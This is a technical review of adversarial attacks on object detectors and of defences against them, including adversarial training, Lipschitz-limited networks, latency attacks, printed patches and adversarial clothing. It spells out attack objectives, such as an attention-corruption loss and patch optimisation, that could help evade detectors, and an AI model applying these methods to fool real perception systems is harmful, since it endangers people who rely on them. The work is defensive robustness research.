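A detector may face attacks that its developers did not use in training. A digital attack, which alters the image file rather than the scene in front of the camera, can differ from the training attack in its objective, norm, budget or source model.

| What is new | Example of a training attack | Example of a test attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Make the detector mislabel objects | Make it miss objects or report phantom ones |
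| Norm | Change every pixel value by up to 8/255 | Change a few pixel values a lot, within an l2 limit |
| Budget | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
| Source model | Computed on the detector under test | Computed on another detector |

A new budget under the same norm is a harder test only if it is larger than the training budget, because every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. A new norm can allow changes that training did not cover. A 300 by 300 colour image holds 270,000 values between 0 and 1. An l2 budget of 5 lets an attacker shift all of them by about 2.5/255, or switch 25 of them from 0 to 1. Training with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 covers only the first of these changes. Attacks built on a different source model are usually weaker, because they follow that model's gradients instead of those of the detector being tested.

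### Training on one attack and testing on others

Winter and colleagues mainly tested attacks with new objectives and budgets. They started from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO, fine-tuned each on VOC photographs altered by a published attack, and tested the result on several attacks with different aims. OSFD tries to cause errors of any kind on as many detectors as possible. EBAD makes a detector label objects wrongly. CAA does the same, but chooses wrong labels that fit the scene. Phantom Sponges uses one fixed pattern for all images to fill the output with phantom objects and slow the detector down.

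The table gives AP50 for YOLOv3. The numbers after EBAD and CAA are strength settings. EBAD 50 changes pixel values by up to 50/255, which visibly distorts the picture.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | CAA 30 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (COCO training only) | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
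| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

In the two EBAD rows, the detector trained at strength 10 scores 70.1 at that strength and 39.3 at strength 50. The one trained at strength 50 scores 70.0 at strength 10 and 66.0 at strength 50, but it loses 7.1 points on clean images.

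In these tests, an attack's objective matters more than its perturbation budget. OSFD changes no pixel value by more than 7/255, yet it lowers the score of the detector trained on EBAD 50 from 68.7 to 49.4. Winter and colleagues also computed a score that ignores wrong labels by treating all classes as one. For the undefended YOLOv3, that score fell from 79.6 to 64.0 under EBAD 50 and to 5.2 under OSFD. Under EBAD, the detector still finds most objects but mislabels them, so training on EBAD gives a detector little practice at separating objects from a corrupted background.

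The detector trained on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD 50 scores within 0.2 points of the OSFD-trained detector on OSFD and within 1.2 points of the EBAD-trained one on EBAD 50, and it scores 73.0 on clean images. It also beats the CAA-trained detector on CAA, an attack it was not trained on, though CAA and EBAD share an aim. The pattern is similar for Faster R-CNN, with larger gaps. Under OSFD, it scores 33.7 when trained on EBAD 50 alone and 65.8 when trained on the same mixture.

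Budgets are also hard to compare across attacks, because which attack has the larger budget can depend on the norm. OSFD has a smaller maximum change per pixel than EBAD 10 (7 against 10), but about twice the total change in the l2 norm. OSFD's images are also more distorted on a learned measure of visible difference (0.20 against 0.11).

### Mixing in clean images

Winter and colleagues also replaced part of the attacked training set with clean images. They concluded that training entirely on attacked images works best, because adding clean images recovers little clean accuracy and greatly reduces robustness. The AP50 scores for training on OSFD support this for YOLOv3 but not for Faster R-CNN. Each detector was tested on OSFD images generated against a detector of the same type.

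| Share of attacked images | YOLOv3: clean | YOLOv3: OSFD | YOLOv3: EBAD 50 | Faster R-CNN: clean | Faster R-CNN: OSFD | Faster R-CNN: EBAD 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 64.1 | 48.0 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 | 76.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 75.7 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 67.4 | 51.5 |

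With YOLOv3, the clean score does not rise steadily as the share of clean training images grows, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. With Faster R-CNN it does, and cutting the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% raises the clean score by 3.3 points. The same change lowers the score under OSFD by 9.4 points but raises it by 4.2 under EBAD 50, the attack not used in training, which suggests that training only on OSFD images had made the detector somewhat too specialised. A developer who expects few attacks could reasonably choose a version trained on 25% or 50% attacked images.

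The training attack also affects these results. A Faster R-CNN trained on CAA images scores 38.0 under OSFD when all of its training images are attacked, but 12.9 when 25% are.

### Why the clean cost is so small

Training on OSFD lowers YOLOv3's clean score by 2.3 points and Faster R-CNN's by 4.8. Li and colleagues' best recipe lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by 10.7 points on VOC, and older recipes lowered it by about 21. The drops probably differ because Li and colleagues computed new attacks against each defended detector, while this benchmark appears to use stored images.

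Winter and colleagues say that they tested the fine-tuned detectors with the same set of attacks as the original ones, and do not mention recomputing the attacked images for the new weights. Their scores strongly suggest that they reused the old images. The detector trained on EBAD 50 scores 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD 10. A reasonably good attack computed on that detector should not raise its score, because the attacker could always submit the unaltered photograph. The detector fine-tuned on clean images also improved under EBAD 10, from 22.0 to 48.7, although ordinary training does not normally protect against white-box attacks. Winter and colleagues attribute this rise to the smaller gap between training and test photographs. If the images were reused, a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning moved the weights away from the ones the attack had been computed on.

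Stored attack images can lose much of their effect when the detector's implementation or the image size changes. An older attack, TOG, cut the score of one YOLOv3 implementation from 78.7 to 1.9, but the same images cut that of another implementation only from 75.8 to 59.5. AFOG, an attack built for transformer detectors, cut DETR's score to 13.2 on images at the size the attack worked with. When Winter and colleagues resized those images to their original dimensions, DETR scored 66.6.

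Training on stored altered images also explains why clean accuracy drops so little. In min-max training, the program recomputes the attack after every weight update, so the detector can't rely on any feature that an attacker can still reverse. Here the altered images stay the same for all 20 or 50 epochs, so the detector can probably learn to handle those particular distortions while keeping most of the fragile features that help on clean photographs. Starting from detectors already trained on COCO will have helped too.

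The benchmark covers a realistic threat, in which an attacker downloads a public detector, computes altered images on it and sends them to a company that has fine-tuned the same detector. The scores of 65 to 70 are evidence of resistance to this attack. They are not comparable with the scores of around 30 in white-box tests, and could presumably fall much lower if an attacker obtained the fine-tuned weights.

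### Transferred and white-box attacks on transformer detectors

The gap between transferred and white-box attacks is widest for recent transformer detectors. One of these is DINO, a descendant of DETR unrelated to the self-supervised training method of the same name. Winter and colleagues tested a version with Swin-L, a large transformer backbone. Transferred CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges images lowered its AP50 of 89.6 by less than 5%. OSFD images lowered it by 15% when computed on Faster R-CNN, 27% on YOLOv3, and 40% on a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone.

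A transformer design alone does not give this protection. DETR, which has a transformer head on a ResNet-50 backbone, lost about 90% or more of its score to every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone lost 86% to OSFD images made using YOLOv3. DINO combines a transformer head with a much larger backbone, and no attack used a similar detector as its source.

With access to DINO's weights, an attacker defeats it easily. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attacked the part of the detector that relates image positions to each other. In a DETR-style encoder, each position in the feature grid computes a score for other positions, and these attention scores determine how much it takes from each. The attack runs the detector once on the clean image and notes which positions lie inside detected boxes. It then sets a false target for their scores and uses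 PGD to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(Z_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^{\star}_{ts}\big)^2,$$

averaged over the encoder's parallel attention heads. Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of object positions, $S$ the number of positions they can draw on, $Z_{ts}$ the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $Z^\star$ the false target. The simplest target makes all scores equal, so that every position on a dog receives the same average of the whole image. Another reverses the order of the scores. The loss contains no labels or boxes.

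Ten steps of this attack with a budget of 8/255 cut the main COCO mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 1.4. AFOG, the strongest earlier white-box attack in the comparison, reduced it to 7.3, while random noise of the same size reduced it to 56.2. Attacks transferred from other models, with twice the budget, reduced it to between 42.3 and 50.7. A larger model was only slightly more robust, as DINO with EVA, a backbone of about a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

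A well-tuned standard attack seems at least as strong against these detectors as an attack on their attention. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of plain PGD on the labelling loss, with a budget of only 4/255, and cut DN-DETR's AP50 to 0.2, which means its mAP was at most 0.2. The attention attack had twice the budget but left a DINO with the same ResNet-50 backbone at an mAP of 4.2, although the detectors and numbers of steps differ. Jayasundara and colleagues tested the attention attack only on undefended detectors, so it remains open whether a DN-DETR trained with Li and colleagues' recipe would also resist it.

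Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, measured how well attacks transfer within the DETR family and to other detectors. Their transfer rate is the mAP lost by the target detector divided by the mAP lost by the source detector, on which the attack was generated. PGD on a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone cut its mAP from 42.0 to 9.5, a loss of 32.5 points. The same images lowered the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone slightly more, a transfer rate of 106%. The rate for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone was 55%, a loss of about 18 points. On KITTI road scenes, PGD images transferred better to Faster R-CNN, at rates of 78% to 86%.

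These rates count somewhat against Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer best between detectors with the same backbone. Here, sharing a detector type mattered more than sharing the exact backbone depth, although the two ResNets are similar. Jayasundara and colleagues also saw strong transfer between DETR and DINO when both had a ResNet-50. Attack images computed on DETR cut that DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.2.

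The white-box scores of Nazeri and colleagues probably understate how vulnerable DETR is. Their PGD attack used steps of about 8/255 or 26/255 per pixel with a perturbation limit of 10/255, and similarly large steps had already made RobustDet look robust.

Most attack images computed on YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN barely affect DINO, so using them in the stored-image method would do little to make DINO more robust. A developer would have to compute the attacks on DINO itself.

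### Limiting how much the output can change

A different approach makes the network less sensitive to any small change, whatever the attacker's aim. LipSSD, the detector of Lébé and colleagues, limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the l2 norm if $L$ is the smallest number for which

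$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every image $x$ and every change $\delta$. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. If each of 16 layers can double a change, the network might multiply it by 65,536. If no layer can stretch a change at all, the output moves by no more than the input did. Suppose such a network scores "dog" 2 points above "background". An attack of l2 size $\delta$ can narrow that gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, so it needs a size of about 1.4 to make the detector miss the dog.

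To enforce the limit, Lébé and colleagues convert the weights of each convolution into a nearly orthogonal matrix, which hardly stretches its input. They also replace the usual activation functions and most of the pooling with versions that preserve size. One pooling layer can still triple the size of a change in its input. They leave the box outputs unconstrained because limiting them might reduce precision too much. The detector can't start from ordinary ImageNet weights, and training takes about twice as long, but once trained it runs at normal speed.

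On VOC, the limit lowers the score on clean images from 78.7 for an ordinary SSD to 56.6 for LipSSD. SLipSSD, a looser version that multiplies each layer's output by a scaling factor, scores 65.1. Under a classification attack with an l2 budget of 3, SSD scores 1.8, LipSSD 16.6 and SLipSSD 7.4.

The classification loss multiplies the class scores by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities, which adjusts the balance further. With two classes and a score gap of 0.5, the detector assigns the right class a probability of 0.62 if $\tau$ is 1 and 0.99 if it is 10. At a low temperature, training therefore keeps widening the gap, so an attacker needs a larger change to close it. Lowering $\tau$ also improved resistance to attacks on the boxes, although it applies only to the classification loss.

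Lébé and colleagues combined the looser version with MTD, which trains on the stronger of a label attack and a box attack. They trained with an l2 budget of 1 and tested with 5, so even the attacks used in training had a new budget. DAG and the three TOG attacks also had objectives not used in training. The TOG variants add phantom objects, make objects vanish or change their labels. The scores are AP50 on VOC.

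| Attack | SSD | SSD with MTD, batch normalisation | SSD with MTD, no batch normalisation | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.7 | 46.6 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification | 0.8 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Localisation | 1.7 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| TOG phantom objects | 0.7 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
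| TOG vanishing | 0.9 | 21.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| TOG mislabelling | 0.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

Without batch normalisation, MTD alone scores 3.6 and 1.4 points higher than MTD combined with the architectural limit on the two attacks used in training. The combination scores higher on all four unseen attacks, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. Its largest gain is under the mislabelling attack, which makes sense because the limit applies to the class scores. These results are fair evidence that MTD specialises in its training attacks and that the architectural limit spreads protection more evenly.

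An attacker, however, will pick the attack that works best. Against MTD alone that is DAG, which leaves 15.1, and against the combination it is the classification attack, which leaves 13.2. The combination is therefore slightly worse against someone who can try all six attacks, and it also loses 2.9 points on clean images. It helps only against attackers who want a specific kind of error.

Removing batch normalisation matters more than either of these differences. MTD scores 46.6 on clean images with it and 64.1 without it, and the version without it does better under every attack. Zhang and Wang's original MTD detector had batch normalisation and scored 48.0, so part of the loss in clean accuracy in the first experiments probably came from this choice. Batch normalisation probably lowers clean accuracy because MTD trains only on attacked images, so the stored averages don't fit clean ones.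 Det-AdvProp keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images to avoid this mismatch. The MTD versions with and without batch normalisation may also differ in their optimiser, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

On narrower datasets, the Lipschitz limit barely lowers clean accuracy. Lébé and colleagues trained detectors without adversarial images on KITTI road scenes and on LARD, which contains simulated views of airport runways from landing aircraft. They limited the test attacks to an l2 norm of 1.

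| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | TOG vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

These images measure 1024 by 1024 pixels, so a budget of 1 spread evenly over all the values is only about 0.14/255. The ordinary SSD collapses on LARD under this small change, which shows how fragile it is on tiny, distant runways. LipSSD still loses three quarters of its score there. On KITTI, when the budget for the localisation attack rises to 3, LipSSD scores 48.9 and the ordinary SSD 7.0. A version built on FCOS gained more under attack on LARD, rising from 16.0 to 67.1 under the classification attack,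 but it lost 7.7 points on clean images. No adversarially trained detector was tested on either dataset, so it is unclear whether MTD would have done as well.

### Attacks that slow a detector down

Latency attacks do their harm through the time that non-maximum suppression needs to sort out thousands of phantom objects. Because this step compares boxes in pairs, Wang and colleagues, who trained detectors by perturbing only the background, model its running time as

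$$T = \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \le N \\ a\,n^2 & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidate boxes, $N$ a threshold that depends on the hardware, and $a$ a constant. Groundswell, an attack reviewed in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), raises the number of candidates in YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000, and the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million.

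An attacker can't compute a gradient of the running time, which depends on things like scheduling and memory caches, as *Overload* (2023) explains. The attacks therefore raise the confidence of as many boxes as possible. Researchers disagree about where the extra time goes. *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (Chen, 2025) traces most of it to minor page faults, short interruptions in which the operating system assigns memory that a program is touching for the first time. Wang and colleagues found that it goes to computing overlaps on small embedded processors and to moving data to and from the main processor on desktop graphics cards. In either case the delay grows with the number of boxes, so a detector that doesn't produce phantom boxes avoids it.

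Adversarial training can restore a detector's speed under attacks that slow it down. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, Wang and colleagues' training restored the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. On the weaker Jetson Xavier NX, the Overload attack slowed an undefended YOLOv5s from 31 to 419 milliseconds per image, while the defended version stayed at 31. The slowdown varies greatly between detectors. In the same test, the attack slowed an undefended YOLOv8s only from 42 to 46 milliseconds.

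MTD also improves robustness to Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, although it trains only on attacks against labels and boxes. On VOC, an undefended YOLOv5s scores an AP50 of 12.8 under Daedalus and 7.5 under Phantom Sponges, and MTD raises these scores to 50.1 and 54.7. The background-only method scores about the same as MTD under Daedalus (50.3) and higher under Phantom Sponges (61.3). These results are among the clearer cases of robustness carrying over to a new attack objective, presumably because all these attacks corrupt the same backbone features.

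Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the Overload attack and measured AP50. The results show when the defence is worth the loss in clean accuracy.

| l2 size of the attack | Undefended | MTD | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| 20 | 66.1 | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| 30 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 68.4 |
| 50 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 59.3 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 49.4 | 53.3 |

The undefended detector is the most accurate at size 10. Background-only training overtakes it by size 20, but MTD overtakes it only by size 30 because MTD loses much more clean accuracy.

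The scores at the largest sizes look too good for detectors trained with a budget of only 1/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images measure 640 by 640, the usual input for YOLOv5, an l2 size of 70 is an average change of about 16/255. Under white-box PGD at 8/255, even detectors trained at that budget lose around half of their clean score or more. Latency attacks probably do less damage because they are designed to create extra boxes, not to erase the real objects, and Phantom Sponges is even designed to preserve those objects. The results therefore show resistance to slowdown, but they are little evidence of how the detectors would perform if an attacker targeted accuracy with the same budget.

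Attackers may not need the detector's weights either. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, *Steal Now and Attack Later* assembles phantom objects from pieces that the attacker collects in advance, and produced them on several common detectors and on Google's commercial image-recognition service.

Some defences are simpler than retraining. A developer can cap the number of boxes that enter non-maximum suppression, but a low cap may discard real objects in a crowd, while a high one lets many phantom boxes through. Another option is to use a detector without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR or its faster variant RT-DETR. Wang and colleagues gave both models images with up to 100 copies of an object, and the running time hardly changed.

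## Tests with patches, printed objects and deployed systems

Attackers on the street usually can't edit a camera's images, but they can put a sticker on a stop sign or wear a patterned shirt. Such patterns change a small part of the image by a large amount. Most adversarial training prepares detectors for small changes to every pixel, so it isn't obvious that it helps against these patterns.

### Why a small per-pixel budget does not cover a sticker

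AdvPatch, the first printable attack on person detectors, puts a square patch on each person, with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch measures 52 by 52 pixels and covers 11% of the area. It can change a pixel by up to 255, from black to white, while the training budget was 4 or 8. The rest of the person doesn't change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the change can reach an l2 norm of about 90, while the attacks in Lébé and colleagues' tests stopped at 5.

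Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(x,\delta,t)), y)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{tv}}(\delta),$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ onto the photograph $x$ after a random transformation $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the detector's confidence in the object. PGD computes a new change for each image. Here a single pattern has to work in all of them, and at every angle, size and brightness that the random transformations produce, which is how it survives outside the computer. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because a distant camera blurs fine detail. AdvPatch also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

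A flat patch fools a detector only when it faces the camera. AdvTexture repeats a tile across a whole garment, so part of the pattern is visible from any side. AdvCaT builds its pattern from four camouflage colours, which makes the clothes look more ordinary, and optimises it on a 3D model of a clothed person.

Patch size strongly affects how well a defence works. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) enlarged the AdvPatch square against a Faster R-CNN that clips unusually large feature values. At the standard size, the defended detector kept an AP50 of at least 53, compared with 37 for an undefended one. This advantage disappeared when the patch's sides were one and a half times as long and the patch was computed against the defence.

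### Whole-image training against patches and clothes

Adversarial training with small changes to every pixel gives some protection against patches, even though patches far exceed the limit on those changes. On the Inria pedestrian photographs, an ordinary Faster R-CNN scores 37.3 under AdvPatch, and one trained on COCO with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe scores 56.1. The trained detector probably relies less on faint texture, so an attacker needs a stronger pattern to mislead it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with measurements of contrast, in which patches made against the trained detector stood out from ordinary image regions at every scale measured, from fine to coarse.

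The protection is uneven, however. Under AdvTshirt, which uses a larger patch that bends with the fabric, the same detector scored only 9.6. For FCOS, the recipe lowered the score under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then optimised a pattern for a real shirt and trousers against a chosen detector. They shifted the pattern at random by up to 10% during optimisation because clothes sit differently on different bodies. Two actors wore the printed clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The attack counted as successful on a video frame if the detector output no box for the person with both confidence and IoU above 0.5.

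| Clothes made to fool | Success against the undefended Faster R-CNN | Success against the adversarially trained one |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended detector | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| The adversarially trained detector | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Three detectors at once, including both of these | 96.1% | 64.8% |

Clothes designed to fool a different detector succeed against the adversarially trained detector in only 5.5% of frames, but an attacker who has its trained weights succeeds in 76.6%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames. That is too few for small differences to mean much, but the gap between these two results is far too large to be due to chance.

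Greater distance did not help the adversarially trained detector as it did most of the other defences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the detector's weakness on small objects, which Li, Chen and Hu had already measured on COCO.

A filter placed in front of such a detector can strengthen it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues use a wavelet transform to separate each image's detail at several scales, then blur every region where the detail exceeds a threshold. An attacker can evade the filter with a low-contrast pattern, but adversarial training makes the detector harder to fool with weak patterns. The filter raised the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN's score from 55.5 to 88.0 under AdvPatch, from 9.6 to 62.0 under AdvTshirt and from 29.1 to 70.1 under AdvTexture. The scores with the filter are the lowest from three attacks designed around it. An ordinary detector with the same filter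 fell to 58.8 under AdvPatch when the attacker limited the contrast.

The argument that the two defences together cover every attack is incomplete. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces little wavelet detail, but ruling out evasion requires the converse, that little detail means a small change. The converse is false because a large area of uniform colour has no detail, as their worked example of a constant image shows. An attack built from broad, smooth blocks of colour might therefore pass the filter with far more than 4/255 of change. Two of their three attacks are designed to find patterns that the filter misses. One penalises wavelet detail while optimising the patch. The other confines the patch to a narrow band of mid-range pixel values, which can still differ from the clothes underneath by much more than 4/255. The combined defence scored 88.0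 and 92.7 against these two attacks under AdvPatch, so the flaw in the argument did not lead to a successful attack in their tests.

They also applied the recipe to YOLOv8, a popular fast detector. Its original backbone lost too much clean accuracy, so they replaced it with a ResNet-50. Even then, the adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored 66.3 on clean pedestrian photographs, compared with 96.0 for Faster R-CNN and 93.9 for FCOS.

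### PBCAT: a patch and a faint perturbation together

Li, Zhu and colleagues designed PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) to train on large local changes and small global ones at once. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta_p$ may change a pixel by up to 64/255, $\delta_g$ by up to 4/255, and the mask $M$ confines $\delta_p$ to selected parts of the objects. For each batch, the program works as follows:

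1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Place a square at random within its box, with sides 0.28 times the diagonal, and cut the square into 64 small ones.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives a gradient for every weight and every pixel.
3. Average the size of the pixel gradients in each small square and keep the 32 squares with the highest averages.
4. Move the pixels in those squares by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Update the faint change to the whole image in the same way, with its own step size.
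5. Update the weights with the gradients from the same pass, and return to step 2 until the batch has gone through eight times.

The random position in step 1 prevents the detector from learning to work out the box from the patch, which it could do if the patch always sat at the same place in the box.

Step 3 replaces a much slower search. Earlier patch training for classifiers tried many positions and ran the network on each. A COCO photograph contains about eight objects, so searching positions for each one would multiply the number of runs. Step 3 instead uses gradients that the backward pass has already computed, which are largest where a change would do the most damage. For the person in the 100 by 240 box, the square has sides of about 74 pixels. The 32 pieces that remain cover exactly as many pixels as an AdvPatch square, but they are spread over twice the area.

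Step 5 reuses gradients with the FreeAT method, which keeps the computation close to that of ordinary training. PBCAT also starts from an adversarially pretrained backbone, as the recipe does.

Li, Zhu and colleagues trained their detectors on all 80 COCO classes and tested them mainly on detecting people. They ran AdvPatch on the Inria photographs and the two clothing attacks on rendered scenes containing a 3D person. The attacker had full access to each detector and its defence. All scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN. Jedi, included for comparison, is a defence that looks for patches and paints over them.

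| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Li, Chen and Hu's recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT gains 21.5 points over the recipe on AdvPatch and 29.7 on AdvTexture, a clothing pattern absent from its training. It loses 0.8 points on clean photographs compared with an undefended detector.

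That small loss is weak evidence of the effect on clean accuracy in general, because the recipe lost only 0.3 points on the same photographs but 12.9 on COCO. Pedestrians in the Inria set are easy to detect. The paper acknowledges that PBCAT slightly lowers clean accuracy, but its main text gives no clean score on COCO.

The gains are smaller on COCO under attack. The test put a patch covering 1% to 5% of the box area on each object and ran 200 steps of PGD inside it. PBCAT scored 37.8 averaged over all classes, 6.1 points more than the recipe. Its advantage was only 1.1 points for FCOS and 0.7 points for DN-DETR.

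The choice of training perturbation matters far more than its general description suggests:

| What training changed | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Every pixel slightly (the recipe) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, with a random half of the small squares | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Both, with the highest-gradient half | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

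Training on patches alone left the detector no better against patches than an undefended one. Adding whole square patches to the faint perturbation helped against AdvPatch but hurt against both kinds of clothing. Only selection by gradient made the combination better in every test. Larger squares didn't help against the clothing either. When Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the side length in a version with 16 pieces, the score under AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn anything from it.

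These swings are a reason for some caution about the headline numbers. The score under AdvTexture is 63.3 in this comparison but 60.2 in the main one, and the paper does not explain the difference. Treating every pixel as its own piece cut the score to 20.4. Li, Zhu and colleagues used the same three attacks to compare design options and to produce the final results. The clothing patterns were not used in training, but the researchers had probably seen results on them when they chose the training settings.

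Protection also varied by detector. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score from 0.1 to 56.8 under AdvCaT but only from 0.0 to 16.8 under AdvTexture. FCOS scored higher under AdvTexture (55.1) than under AdvCaT (26.0). An attacker who could choose the clothes would therefore use AdvTexture against DN-DETR and AdvCaT against FCOS.

Both patterns are also restricted, one to a repeating tile and the other to a small set of colours. The clothes of Zhang, Hu and colleagues had neither restriction, and in a digital test those clothes cut the recipe's detector to 6.0, compared with 30.5 and 39.6 here. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test PBCAT on such clothes. Their physical evidence is four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, in which the PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames. The attacks' creators had recorded these videos earlier, so the clothes were not made to fool PBCAT.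 Clothes made for another detector had fooled even the recipe's detector in only 5.5% of frames.

### KDAT and the missing trade-off

KDAT, a distillation method from Levi and colleagues, raised scores on both clean and attacked images.

KDAT starts from a finished detector and copies it. One copy, the teacher, keeps its weights and processes only clean images. The other, the student, trains for 30 epochs on 200 photographs, each with several patched versions. The loss adds four terms, each of the form

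$$L_i = B\,\ell_i(x) + \frac{A}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_i(x^{\text{adv}}_j),$$

with $A$ and $B$ setting the balance between patched and clean images. One term is the ordinary detection loss. The other three measure how far the student's internal features, class probabilities and objectness scores lie from the teacher's. (For DETR, which has no objectness score, the last term compares the decoder's outputs.) When comparing features on a patched image, the teacher receives the photograph with a black square in place of the patch. This teaches the student to ignore the patched area instead of guessing what is behind it. If the student does better than the teacher on a clean image, its own clean outputs become the target.

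The table gives AP50 on COCO, first on clean images and then under attack, after training on DPatch patches only. The Google patch is an older attack that was not used in training. "Plain" means ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

| Detector | Test patch | Undefended | Plain | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | DPatch | 58.9 / 35.2 | 57.9 / 47.0 | 61.3 / 50.1 |
| DETR | Google | 54.8 / 31.0 | 57.2 / 41.0 | 57.9 / 43.5 |
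| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 48.3 / 22.9 | 35.1 / 28.5 | 50.6 / 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Google | 51.9 / 16.4 | 30.8 / 20.1 | 50.1 / 31.6 |

The clean gain isn't universal even here, since Faster R-CNN loses 1.8 points in the last row.

Much of the difference from the usual trade-off probably comes from the choice of test images. Levi and colleagues kept only the photographs on which a patch had fooled the undefended detector, so that detector's clean score changes from row to row. Because that detector failed on all of these images under attack, almost any other detector will look better on them under attack, and perhaps a little better on the clean versions too. Plain adversarial training also gained 2.4 clean points for DETR in one row.

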